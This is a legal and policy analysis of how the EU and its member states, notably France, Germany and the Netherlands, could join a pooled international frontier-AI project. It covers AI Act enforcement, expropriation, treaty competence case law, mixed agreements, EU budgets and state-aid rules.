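For a project among allies, the obstacle might be small. A general EU authorisation already covers exports of most listed items to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, if the exporter registers and reports. These are all the non-EU founders in Forethought's draft treaty except South Korea. But if France added model weights to a national list, it would also set the terms on which companies could export them.

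### The AI Act

The AI Act gives the Union its strongest direct power over model developers. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and has been able to impose penalties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, including the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

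The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral reached its target of €1 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €30 million, about 1% of what it raised in September. For a company of this size, losing the European market is a much more serious threat than the fine.

These powers don't allow the Commission to pass a model to a pooled project. It may examine a model only to check compliance or study systemic risks, and it must protect trade secrets. It also couldn't use these powers to stop Mistral from licensing a model to a project abroad, as long as the company followed the rules in Europe.

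The Act would help more with the oversight of training that Forethought's treaty requires. The Commission can already do some of the checking and can use outside experts. But it would need new legislation to let foreign inspectors in or to enforce a treaty's limit on the size of training runs.

### Compulsory purchase and its limits

National law can give governments the strongest power over private labs, which is to expropriate them. The French constitution allows the state to take private property when public necessity clearly requires it, if the state pays fair compensation in advance. Ordinary expropriation procedures cover land and buildings, so taking over Mistral would require an act of parliament. France passed such a law for banks and industrial groups in 1982, after the Constitutional Council had rejected the first version's compensation rules and forced the government to pay more.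 Germany's constitution also allows expropriation for the public good, under a law that sets the compensation.

At the September valuation, acquiring Mistral would cost at least €21 billion, more than a tenth of the Union's annual budget. That would make little sense if the project needed only a copy of the company's model weights. A law that compelled Mistral to license the weights would be cheaper, but it would need its own justification and a way to price an asset that has no market.

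Since 2023, France's defence code has also allowed the government to requisition people, goods and services when a threat endangers activities essential to the nation or is serious enough to activate France's international defence commitments. In theory, the government could requisition engineers. The measures must be proportionate and end once they are no longer necessary, so this emergency power suits a cyberattack or a war much better than a research project lasting many years.

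The Union has no general power to nationalise a company. Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves each member state to decide its own system of property ownership, so EU law doesn't prevent France from nationalising Mistral or Germany from keeping its labs private. In 2025 the Council and the Parliament agreed on an EU-wide compulsory licence for crises, but it covers patents and similar rights, while companies usually protect unreleased model weights by keeping them secret.

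Article 345 doesn't free governments from the rest of EU law, though. In the *Essent* case of 2013, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch law that barred private investors from owning electricity and gas networks. The Court accepted that Article 345 covered this choice of public ownership, but held that the law still restricted the free movement of capital. The Netherlands therefore had to show that the law served a public interest and was proportionate. Its reasons for choosing public ownership could count towards that justification.

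The Court was stricter with golden shares, which give a government special rights in a company beyond its ordinary votes. In 2002 it ruled against France over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The French minister could approve or refuse large shareholdings and oppose the sale of certain assets, and investors had no precise criteria for predicting the minister's decisions. On the same day, the Court upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only specific decisions about strategic assets, had to do so within a short deadline, and could be challenged in court.

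A French golden share in Mistral would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it followed the Belgian model. The minister could have, say, three weeks to oppose a sale or exclusive licence of unreleased weights for stated security reasons. But France would only gain another veto and still couldn't make the company contribute.

### Whose consent would Mistral need?

Suppose France has agreed to join a pooled project based in Canada, with American and Japanese members. The project asks France for Mistral's best model and 100 of the company's researchers for three years.

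Some of Mistral's weights need nobody's permission to obtain. Its Large 4 model has about a trillion parameters, and the company had promised to publish the weights on 27 October, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). Mistral released them late that month, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), so the project could download them tomorrow, subject to the licence. Since Large 4 is behind the best American models, however, the project would probably care more about unreleased models, training methods and staff. For these it might need the consent of:

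- Mistral's management, and the founders if they still control the votes;
- any investors with a contractual veto over major transfers of technology, while the Scaleup Europe Fund would also check its intellectual property condition;
- customers and data suppliers whose contracts limit how Mistral may reuse their material;
- the French export authority, if the weights or technical data are under control;
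- the French economy minister, if the project buys control of Mistral or part of its business;
- competition authorities, if control changes hands and the deal is large enough;
- each of the 100 researchers.

If Mistral kept the original weights and licensed a copy to the project, there would be no acquisition to screen or merger to review. Locating the project in Canada would also help, because Canada is associated with part of Horizon Europe, though American members might still want copies at home. Most of the remaining consents would have to come from private parties, and France could not replace those by signing a treaty.

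The researchers are the least certain part of France's contribution. French law lets a company lend staff to another organisation on a non-profit basis, but each employee has to agree. If the project bought a whole research unit, the employment contracts would normally pass to the new owner, but the employees could resign. Even if each of the 100 researchers independently had a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all would accept is below 1%. France would do better to promise 100 funded posts and let the project recruit for them.

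Mensch described talent as Europe's first advantage in AI and warned that skilled people leave when Europe lacks innovative companies to attract them. Compulsory purchase could also drive them away. A government might pay €21 billion for Mistral, gain full rights over its weights and then lose many of its researchers to a competitor after a few months' notice.

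## What can the European Union sign under its treaties?

The European Union can make treaties with other countries, although it can't nationalise Mistral and needs others' agreement to use much of Europe's public compute. Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), these treaties bind the EU institutions and all 27 member states, including any government that voted against them. How much of a pooled AI project the Union could sign up to depends on what the treaty covers, because research, AI regulation and security follow different rules.

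### Research is open to both

Under ordinary shared competence, EU law gradually displaces national law. Once the Union has regulated what an electricity bill must show, for example, a member state can make its own rules only on points the Union has left open, or after the Union has withdrawn its rules, according to the TFEU's *Part One Principles*.

Article 4(3) makes an exception for research, technological development and space. The Union can set up and run programmes in these areas, but its competence is parallel to that of the member states, because using it "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs". The Union could pay for one frontier model through Horizon Europe while Germany paid for a competing one. If the Union joined a pooled research project, Germany could still join too, or start another project with Japan, as long as it respected its duty to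 cooperate sincerely with the Union.

The boundary of research is less clear. The British government's *Balance of competences review*, written while the United Kingdom was a member, noted uncertainty about how to classify the research competence. It treated innovation as a field where the Union may only support what member states do, and the TFEU puts industry in the same category. Training a model to test a new method is clearly research, but selling access to the model, as a project that pays profits to shareholders would, looks more like industrial policy. If the treaty also opened its members' markets to those sales, that part would fall under trade policy, where only the Union may act.

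### The Union's research tools

The research articles in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* give the Union several ways to take part in a project. Article 180 makes research cooperation with non-EU countries and international organisations one of the Union's tasks, and Article 186 allows it to sign agreements for that purpose. The Union uses such agreements to associate countries like Canada and South Korea to Horizon Europe.

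Article 186 covers only cooperation that helps to implement the Union's framework programme for research, which is Horizon Europe until the end of 2027. A pooled frontier project would therefore need a place in that programme or its successor. The Parliament and the Council can adapt the programme as circumstances change, but the law that creates it also caps the Union's spending on it.

Articles 187 and 188 allow the Council to set up joint undertakings, such as EuroHPC, or any other structure that Union research needs. The Council acts on a proposal from the Commission and must consult the Parliament, but doesn't need its approval. A new joint undertaking could serve as the European arm of a pooled project. It would collect money and access time from the Union, governments and companies and pass them on, much as a European agency does for the ITER fusion reactor. The Union would still need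 an international agreement with the project's other members, because EU law can't bind Japan or the United States.

Two other articles suit a smaller group of countries. Under Article 184, some member states can finance a supplementary research programme, with or without Union money. Under Article 185, the Union can join a programme that several member states run and help manage it. If France, Germany and the Netherlands founded a laboratory to represent them in a pooled project, the Union could become a partner in the laboratory. In either case, the Parliament and the Council would have to legislate first, and the countries concerned would have to agree.

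### From mandate to conclusion

Article 218 of the TFEU sets out how the Union makes a treaty. The Council takes all the main decisions, normally by qualified majority.

| Step | Who starts it | What the Council decides | The Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Commission recommends talks | Whether to open them, who negotiates and with what instructions | Receives information |
| Negotiation | The negotiator, usually the Commission | Any new instructions; it can also name a committee that the negotiator must consult | Receives information |
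| Signature | The negotiator proposes it | Whether to sign, and whether to apply the agreement provisionally | Receives information |
| Conclusion | The negotiator proposes it | Whether the Union accepts the agreement as binding | Gives or refuses consent, or offers an opinion |
| Decisions under the agreement | The Commission proposes a position | How the Union will vote in bodies the agreement has set up | Receives information |

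An agreement usually needs the same majority as decisions on the Union's gigafactory time, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have almost half of that population, but they couldn't block an agreement by themselves because blocking one on population takes at least four governments.

Some agreements require unanimity. The Council of the EU's *International agreements* page mentions association agreements and agreements on taxation, where EU legislation also needs every government's vote. Association agreements, such as the Union's agreements with Norway and Ukraine, create a close relationship with reciprocal rights and obligations. Despite the name, a country's association to Horizon Europe is usually a simpler research agreement. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to base a pooled project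 on Article 186 and avoid calling it an association, since that would give each of the 27 governments a veto. Foreign and security policy also generally requires unanimity, and if an agreement is mainly about such policy, the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs takes over the Commission's role.

The Parliament can reject an agreement but can't amend it. In 2010 it refused consent to an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank transfer data, days after the agreement took provisional effect. Almost any pooled project would need the Parliament's consent, which is required for agreements that have important costs, set up a specific institutional framework (as a project with its own governing board would), or fall in fields where the Parliament and the Council normally legislate together.

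Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court says no, the agreement can't enter into force unless the negotiators amend it or the Union changes its treaties. The Court took almost two years to give its opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore. A government outvoted in the Council on a pooled project could use such a request to delay it.

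The last row of the table would matter most once a project was running. Before the project's governing board took any decision with legal effects, the Council would have to adopt the Union's position. That might be manageable for releasing a model's weights, which Forethought treats as a major decision. It would be far too slow if the board had to stop a dangerous training run overnight, so the Council would need to agree on instructions in advance. The Council can authorise the negotiator to accept some changes to the agreement itself, such as a higher compute threshold, through a simplified procedure.

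### When only the Union may sign

Outside trade policy, Article 3(2) TFEU gives the Union the sole right to make an agreement if:

- an EU law provides for the agreement;
- the Union needs the agreement in order to exercise its internal powers;
- the agreement may affect common EU rules or alter their scope.

The rule about common EU rules comes from a dispute over lorry drivers' hours. In 1962, five of the six countries then in the European Economic Community, the Union's forerunner, signed an agreement with other European states on the working conditions of international road crews. English-speaking lawyers call it ERTA. Too few countries ratified it, and negotiations on a new version started in 1967. In March 1969, during these talks, the Council adopted a Community regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later it decided that the six governments would negotiate and sign the new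 agreement themselves. The Commission sued the Council, arguing that only the Community could now make such an agreement.

In its *Judgment of 31. 3. 1971 — Case 22/70* (1971), the Court agreed with the Commission that once the Community adopts common rules to carry out a common policy, member states may no longer make agreements with outside countries that affect those rules, either individually or together. The founding treaty's transport articles didn't mention international agreements, but the 1969 regulation was enough to give the Community the power to make one and to take that power away from the governments. The Commission still lost the case because the negotiations had begun before the regulation existed, and the Court accepted that changing the negotiators so late could have endangered the talks.

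Governments would struggle to use that excuse for AI, because the Union passed the AI Act in 2024, before anyone started negotiating a pooled project.

The Court has since widened the rule. In a 1993 opinion, it extended the rule to EU rules outside a specific common policy, according to *External relations of the European Union and its Member States*. It most recently extended the rule in January 2026, in a case against Hungary that Molnár (2026) analyses in *Addicted to Exclusivity in EU External Action*.

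Hungary voted against the Council's agreed position on cannabis in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The Union is only an observer there, while 12 of its member states had votes at the time. But an EU law on drug trafficking defines drugs by reference to the UN's lists, so a change to the lists could alter criminal penalties under EU law. The Court decided that this risk was enough to give the Union exclusive power over the matter, even though member states had to cast the votes.

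Molnár thinks the Court made it easier for the Union's competence to become exclusive. The Court had held in its 1993 opinion that competence does not become exclusive where both the EU law and the international agreement only set minimum standards. Hungary relied on that exception, but the Court dismissed the argument in a short sentence, without examining how far the EU law harmonised national rules.

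The same thing could happen with AI if the Union amended the AI Act to apply its strictest duties to every model on a pooled project's list of dangerous systems. Each vote to change the list would then change EU law, and Germany's delegate would have to follow the Union's position even if Germany had its own seat.

### A treaty with three chapters

Suppose ten countries draft a treaty for a pooled project. Its research chapter provides for joint training runs and shared results. Its model-safety chapter requires the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations and gives inspectors access to frontier models on the members' markets. Its security chapter covers staff vetting, intelligence about attempts to steal model weights, and military use of the results.

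| Chapter | Who has the competence? | Who could sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Both, in parallel | The Union, member states or both |
| Model safety | Probably the Union alone, because of the AI Act | The Union |
| Security | Mainly the member states | The member states taking part |

The research chapter is the easiest to sign. Article 4(3) TFEU leaves both the Union and its member states free to join it, and the Union's existing programmes don't change that.

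The model-safety chapter would overlap with the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. If France promised the other members that it would stop any large training run the project had refused, a developer in Paris would face a condition that isn't in the Act and that a developer in Munich wouldn't face. After the Hungarian judgment, the Commission would only have to show that the chapter might affect the Act's rules. The exception for minimum standards wouldn't help France much, because the Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI. The Union has already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name.

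But the AI Act doesn't cover everything a pooled project would do. It exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, most research and testing before a model reaches the market, and AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If the safety chapter dealt only with the project's own unreleased models, the Union's claim to exclusive competence would be much weaker. A government that wanted to sign the safety chapter itself would therefore have a reason to keep it narrow, while the Commission would have a reason to extend it to every powerful model on the European market.

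The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Union couldn't conclude the whole security chapter, though it might be able to conclude a modest one. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, takes the view that national competence over part of an agreement doesn't require governments to become parties if that part is ancillary to the rest (Niedźwiedź 2019, *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*). A few provisions on passwords and confidential documents could be ancillary to joint research. A duty to share intelligence, or rules on building weapons with the project's models, would be hard to describe that way.

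### Why mixed agreements take so long

As drafted, the treaty needs the Union's signature for model safety and national signatures for security, so neither side could conclude all of it alone. It would have to be a mixed agreement, with both the Union and member states as parties, which lawyers call obligatory mixity. As Niedźwiedź explains, mixity can also be facultative, meaning the Union could legally conclude the agreement alone but governments insist on joining. They usually want to keep watch over powers they share with the Union.

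The Union concludes its part of a mixed agreement under Article 218, and each participating member state ratifies the agreement under its own constitution. When all member states take part, ratification can involve nearly 40 national and regional parliamentary chambers.

CETA, the trade agreement between the Union and Canada, shows how a regional parliament can delay a Union agreement. Negotiators finished the text in 2014 after five years. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium with about 3.6 million people, refused to let the Belgian government sign. It objected mainly to special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments, and to possible effects on Walloon farmers. Belgium needed its regions' consent, and the Union wouldn't sign without Belgium, so Canada and the Union had to postpone their signing summit. Wallonia gave way at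 the end of the month after obtaining further assurances and a promise that Belgium would ask the Court about the tribunals. The Court approved them in 2019.

Most of CETA has nevertheless applied since September 2017 through provisional application, which puts all or part of an agreement into effect before every party has ratified it. The Council approved this when it authorised the signature, though in practice it waited for the Parliament's consent before CETA began to apply. Provisional application covered only the Union's competences, so the investor tribunals still required national ratification, which ten member states had not completed in 2024.

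A pooled project could begin the same way, with the Union provisionally applying the research and model-safety chapters while national parliaments debated security. That would work reasonably well for annual payments or computing time, which the Union could stop if ratification failed. It would work much less well for sharing weights, because nobody could reliably take them back if a parliament rejected the treaty three years later. The other members might also hesitate to build a data centre in a country whose parliament hadn't yet accepted the rules for protecting it.

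Negotiators can reduce the delay by splitting a treaty. The Union did this with Singapore after the Court found in 2017 that it could not conclude parts of their planned agreement without the member states. The Union concluded most of the trade provisions alone, and they took effect in 2019. The rules on investment protection went into a separate mixed agreement. For AI, this would mean one treaty on research and model safety with the Union as a party, and another on security among the governments concerned. But the non-European members might refuse to sign the first until they had the second, particularly if they were contributing their best models.

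A mixed agreement doesn't need all 27 member states to join. The Union and most of its members are parties to COTIF, an international convention on rail transport, but Cyprus and Malta, which have no railways, are not. If only Germany and the Netherlands joined a pooled project alongside the Union, the treaty could come into force after those two countries and the Union had ratified it. The other 25 would still vote in the Council on whether the Union should take part.

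### When the Union may act alone without exclusive competence

In COTIF, the Court also clarified what the Union can do where its competence isn't exclusive. In 2014 the Council adopted a common position on changes to the convention, some of which concerned contracts for carrying goods by rail and using railway vehicles. Germany voted against it and sued. It argued that the Union had no rules on several of these matters, and that the Union could act internationally only where Article 3(2) gave it exclusive competence.

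The Court rejected this in 2017 in *Germany v Council*. It separated the question of whether the Union has an external competence from the question of whether that competence is exclusive, which Germany had conflated. Under Article 216, the Union may make an agreement if it needs one to achieve an objective of its policies. Improving international rail traffic fits the objectives of its transport policy, so the Union could take a position even without existing EU rules on rail contracts.

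The ruling is a limited precedent for the Union signing alone. The case concerned the Union's position inside an existing convention, COTIF, and 26 member states were themselves parties to it at the time, as an opinion in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2019) notes. But the Court's reasoning also applies to new agreements. Niedźwiedź concludes that the Union may conclude an agreement by itself if it has shared competence over the entire agreement.

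The Court also explained its opinion on Singapore, which had appeared to require the member states' participation wherever competence was shared. It said it had only acknowledged the political fact that there was no prospect of a majority in the Council for the Union to act alone on those provisions. The Council therefore decides whether the Union acts alone in areas of shared competence. If enough governments wanted the Union alone to sign a treaty on research and model safety, the law probably wouldn't stop them. The main obstacle would be governments that wanted to sign the treaty themselves.

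Under parallel competence, if the Union alone signed a research treaty, Germany could still sign later in its own right, provided that the other members accepted it. In transport, by contrast, competence is shared, and Germany could no longer use its own on a matter once the Union had used its competence to take a position.

A pooled project could copy the voting rule in the agreement by which the Union joined COTIF, the international rail convention, set out in the *Council Decision of 16 June 2011* (2011). On matters within the Union's exclusive competence, the Union votes for its members. On shared matters, either the Union or its member states vote, but never both. When the Union votes, it has as many votes as it has member states in the convention. Under this rule, if Germany, the Netherlands and the Union were all parties to a project, Europe would have two votes, because the Union's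 membership would not add one.

The Union and its members would still have to decide who speaks at each meeting. Niedźwiedź explains that in meetings under COTIF, they decide who votes on a mixed question by which of them holds most of the competence. If they can't agree on a common position, each may speak and vote only on matters that clearly fall within its own competence. A pooled AI project would raise many questions that are hard to classify, such as whether to delay a model that could help with both drug discovery and biological weapons.

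### What the Union could afford to promise

The Council can approve most treaties by qualified majority, but all 27 governments must agree on the long-term budget that would pay for a pooled project. This budget, the multiannual financial framework, covers seven years and sets a spending ceiling for each one. The Parliament must consent before the Council can adopt it. The Union can't run an ordinary budget deficit, and it may not adopt measures with appreciable costs unless the money fits under the ceilings.

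Little money is left in the Union's current budget framework. It gives Horizon Europe €95.5 billion for 2021–2027, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026), and the Union has already spent or allocated most of this. EUbusiness' *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget* (2026) reports that the Council and the Parliament agreed in November on the budget for 2027, the framework's final year. If the Union signed a pooling treaty next year, it would have to take money from existing programmes or delay its main payments until 2028.

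The Commission's plan for the next budget framework, which runs from 2028 to 2034, would spend nearly €2 trillion, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). Two parts of the plan could pay for frontier AI. The next Horizon Europe would receive €175 billion, and a new European Competitiveness Fund to support industry would include more than €50 billion for digital technology.

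On 10 November the Parliament's research committee called for raising the Horizon budget to €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Seven university and research associations want at least that much and a start in January 2028. They also ask for a protected research budget with predictable annual funding, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), a report on their joint event.

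The governments, by contrast, are moving towards a smaller overall budget. In October, Ireland, which chairs most Council meetings until the end of the year, proposed cutting the total by 8%, to €1.6 trillion (The Irish Times, *EU presidency proposes 8% cut to 2028-2034 EU budget to €1.6tn*, 2026). Most of the gap between that figure and the Commission's €2 trillion comes from leaving out future inflation. European Council President António Costa then suggested a 10% cut to the total, with a 21% cut to external action (The New Union Post, *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe*, 2026).

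National leaders met on 26 November and were still "light years away" from a deal, according to The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026). The next day, the newspaper's *Brussels political theatre sets stage for marathon EU budget showdown* (2026) described leaders defending national interests in public while preparing for long negotiations in private.

If research were cut by the average 10%, the next Horizon Europe would have about €158 billion, or €22.5 billion a year. Under Forethought's plan, an average founder other than the United States would owe just under $19 billion, or roughly €16 billion. The Union could pay that over seven years with a tenth of the research budget. If the money were due within two years, it would take more than a third of each year's budget, and universities and laboratories in all 27 countries would lose funding. If the Union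 replaced both Germany and the Netherlands as founders, it would owe twice as much.

The Union could look for money outside the framework. In 2020 it agreed to borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic, but every government had to agree to a decision guaranteeing the debt, and every member state had to approve that decision under its own constitution. Doing the same for AI could take as long as ratifying a mixed agreement. It would be faster for willing governments to add national money to the Union's contribution, though each would probably want a say in how the project spent it.

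A careful Commission negotiator would promise a fixed sum up to 2034 and make anything later depend on future budgets. The Commission can't make even that promise yet, because the governments haven't agreed on the next long-term budget. If they fail to agree by the end of 2027, that year's spending ceilings will carry over, but the law behind Horizon Europe will expire unless the Union extends or replaces it. The Union could then have the legal power to join a research project but no research programme to pay for it.

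## What could a national government promise without the Union?

If Canada invited Germany into a pooled project, the German government could negotiate and sign in its own name without waiting for the Union's next budget, then ask the Bundestag for approval and money. France and the Netherlands could do the same under their own constitutions. Because research is a parallel competence, all three could join even if the Union had a project of its own.

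A national government would find it easier to sign an agreement to pool frontier AI than to carry it out. The EU treaties reserve some decisions, mostly about security, for national governments, but EU law still governs much of what a government might do with its money, companies and computers.

### What the treaties leave to governments

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes each government solely responsible for its own country's national security. Germany therefore decides which engineers receive a security clearance and what its intelligence services tell Japan about attempts to steal model weights.

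Article 346 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* adds two specific protections. A government may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. France could use this to keep the details of a data centre's defences from the Commission. A government may also take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with producing or trading arms, munitions and war material. The Council listed the products this covers in 1958 and can change the list only unanimously.

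The Union can act in foreign and defence policy, but governments keep control. Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union generally requires unanimity, rules out legislation and leaves the Court of Justice very little jurisdiction. Article 42(4) also requires unanimity for defence decisions. Once the Union has acted, though, Article 24 obliges every government to comply.

### How a security label shifts power

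If a project trained models for medicine and physics, the Union could join it by qualified majority, with the Commission negotiating and the Parliament giving consent. If the project's main purpose were instead to defend allied networks and supply allied armies, the Union would probably need all 27 governments to agree, and the Parliament could lose its right to refuse. One government could then keep the Union out, but it couldn't stop Germany from joining on its own.

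Whether a project is labelled military or civilian also affects who can pay for it. Horizon Europe funds almost exclusively civilian research, so a military project would lose access to the Union's main research budget. Germany, however, could fund a military project more easily than a civilian one. Since March 2025 its constitution has exempted spending on defence, intelligence services and the protection of IT systems from the national borrowing limit, once that spending exceeds 1% of economic output. If an AI project counted as science instead, the German finance minister might have to cut other programmes to pay for it.

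EU legislation often leaves security to national governments as well. The AI Act exempts purely military and national security uses. Article 4 of the Commission's draft EU Space Act would let member states exempt activities that serve national security, according to Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act*, which argues for removing the clause.

A government that wants to limit the Commission's involvement has good reason to describe a project as a security programme, but the description has to be accurate. Measures taken under the arms exception in Article 346 may not distort competition in products that aren't specifically for military purposes, and governments must show in each case why they need the exception, as Verfassungsblog explains.

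A Finnish case from 2012 suggests how this would apply to AI. Finland's armed forces had bought a turntable for testing electronic equipment without following the EU's procurement procedure. The Court of Justice ruled that if the turntable had largely similar civilian uses, the army's intention to use it for military purposes wasn't enough to exempt the purchase. The turntable also had to have been specially designed, developed or modified for those purposes. By that standard, a Mistral model rebuilt to guide drones might qualify, but the general model it was based on, which Mistral also sells to banks, almost certainly wouldn't.

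### What Privacy International decided

Governments have also argued that national security puts a measure outside EU law. The Court rejected this argument in *Privacy International* (C-623/17) in 2020. British law allowed a minister to order telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies, including records of who had contacted whom and from where. When the campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice, the British government replied that Article 4(2) TEU left the matter to the member states.

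The Court accepted that governments define their own security interests, but held that a security purpose alone can't make EU law inapplicable. The orders required private companies to process their customers' data, and an EU directive regulated that processing. The Court found that the directive ruled out such general and indiscriminate transfers.

If the agencies had collected the data themselves, without placing duties on the companies, that directive wouldn't have applied. The same distinction would matter for a pooled project. When French military engineers train a model on a classified computer with the ministry's own data, little EU law applies. But if France ordered Mistral to hand over its customers' conversations as training data for the project, the EU's data protection rules would apply, whatever the reason for the order.

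National security can still justify broader measures than other purposes can. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, the Court allowed governments to order the general retention of communications data for a limited period when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security. Courts must be able to review such an order. The scope of EU law in this area remains difficult to define, and *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls it "unclear and convoluted".

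### The duty to cooperate

A government that may legally act alone still owes the Union sincere cooperation. Article 4(3) TEU requires member states to help the Union carry out its tasks and to avoid anything that could jeopardise its objectives. The Court showed how demanding this duty can be in *Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07).

Sweden wanted a worldwide ban on PFOS, a long-lasting industrial chemical. Both the Union and its member states belonged to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts such substances, and they shared competence in this area. In July 2005 a Council working group planned to nominate PFOS under a different agreement first, once the Commission had proposed EU controls. The group postponed choosing substances to propose for the convention. Eight days later, Sweden proposed PFOS for the convention by itself.

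Sweden argued that the Council had taken no decision and that Sweden couldn't wait indefinitely for one. Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and the United Kingdom supported it. The British government warned that the Commission's view would in practice give the Union an exclusive competence that it didn't have in law.

The Court ruled against Sweden in 2010. It found that there was a common strategy not to propose PFOS yet, and that such a strategy doesn't need a particular form if its content can be proved. In this case, Council conclusions and the minutes of the working group proved it. The duty to cooperate applies whether or not the Union's competence is exclusive. By acting alone, Sweden had split the Union's international representation and risked binding the Union to a rule it hadn't chosen to propose.

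Delgado Casteleiro and Larik criticise this line of cases in *The Duty to Remain Silent*, arguing that the Court has turned a duty to make best efforts into a strict duty not to act.

Timing would therefore matter for a government considering a pooled project. While the Union has no plans, Germany can negotiate fairly freely. Once the Commission has proposed concerted action to the Council, governments have special duties to act or hold back. If the Council then authorises the Commission to negotiate, governments must at least cooperate closely with the Commission. Even an informal agreement in a working group to wait for the 2028 budget could create legal problems for a government that signed up to a project the following week.

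Germany would have better arguments than Sweden did. A duty to stay out of a research project indefinitely would be hard to reconcile with parallel competence. In Sweden's case, the Union was also already a party to the Stockholm Convention. If the Union had neither joined the pooled project nor planned to, Germany's membership wouldn't place any new obligation on the Union.

The remedy is also slow. Almost five years passed between Sweden's proposal and the judgment, and the convention's members restricted PFOS in 2009, before the Court ruled. The Court declared that Sweden had broken the treaty and ordered it to pay the Commission's costs. A similar judgment against a government that had shared model weights would come too late to get them back.

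Exclusive competence is a firmer limit. Germany couldn't promise its partners lower tariffs on imported chips or an exemption from the AI Act, and the ERTA rule might stop it from accepting treaty limits on training. Its partners would need to get those promises from the Union.

### When national money needs the Commission's approval

National governments control their research budgets, but they can't give the money to companies as they please. Article 107 TFEU generally prohibits state aid, which is public money that gives particular businesses an advantage, distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Under Article 108, a government must notify the Commission of planned aid and wait for approval, unless an exemption applies. The Commission can order unlawful aid to be repaid with interest. For example, it made Ireland collect about €13 billion from Apple, although the Irish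 government fought the order in court.

Whether a contribution counts as aid depends on who receives it and on what terms:

- Germany could probably pay an international organisation for non-commercial research without approval.
- It could buy shares in a commercial project if a private investor would have accepted the same terms.
- A grant to a German company to build models for the project would normally be aid, and a large one would probably need individual approval.

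Governments can fund military projects more easily. Stas (2025), in *The EU's Defense Readiness Roadmap And Omnibus*, explains that the Commission now regards aid for investment in defence production as "normally" covered by Article 346, so governments needn't notify the Commission of it. The exception still applies only to military products, and the Commission can take a government to court for misusing it. But Stas notes that governments have used the exception extensively and the Commission has been reluctant to sue. A government might therefore be able to define military AI broadly without being sued, but the company that took the money would bear some of the risk.

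Governments can also ask together for approval to subsidise an ambitious cross-border industrial project that the market wouldn't fund, known as an important project of common European interest (IPCEI). The Commission normally expects at least four member states to take part, so a government acting alone can't use this route.

Nineteen member states designed the first such project for AI under German coordination, and 11 of them plan to give aid to companies taking part directly, according to *La Comisión acoge con satisfacción el diseño del primer proyecto importante* (European Commission's Representation in Spain, 2026). Those 11 said they would start submitting draft notifications in September 2026. The Commission has helped them prepare, but it must still assess whether the projects meet its criteria, and governments can't pay out the aid until it approves them.

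More than €10 billion is due to go into the project, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026), an article on the German technology site Heise. The money would come from national governments and probably also from private sources, with no large contribution from the Union. An earlier cloud computing project suggests how they might split the cost. Seven member states provided up to €1.2 billion and expected another €1.4 billion from companies, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion of state aid*. With the same split, €10 billion for the AI project would include about €4.6 billion of public money, or a little over €400 million from each of the 11 governments.

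The AI project also shows how long this takes, as it took almost two years to reach the first draft notifications. Thirteen member states endorsed the idea in November 2024, according to the Dutch enterprise agency RVO's *Value Chain Description* (2025). Germany invited companies to submit ideas in December 2025, and the Luxembourg government's *Call for expression of interest* (2026) followed in May 2026.

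Little of this money would suit a frontier project anyway. Germany's call covers foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, but concentrates on industrial uses such as robotics and materials research, according to Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* (2025). The Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation likewise describes specialised models trained on industrial data. To move its share into a pooled project, a government would have to redesign its subsidy and seek approval again.

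### What France, Germany and the Netherlands could deliver

France has Europe's leading AI company, Germany has Europe's largest public AI supercomputer, and the Netherlands has neither. Their budgets are hard to compare because governments spread AI research across ministries and agencies. The headline plans below cover periods that have already ended, but they still give a sense of scale.

| | France | Germany | Netherlands |
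|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI money | €1.5 billion promised for 2018–2022 | €5 billion promised up to 2025 | €130 million in national and regional money for an AI factory |
| Public compute available now | Jean Zay, with about 1,500 H100 chips | Half of JUPITER, about 12,000 H100-equivalents | Snellius, with a few hundred H100 chips |
| Influence over a lab | Customer and part-owner of Mistral | Owner of public research centres, but of no comparable company | Indirect, through ASML |

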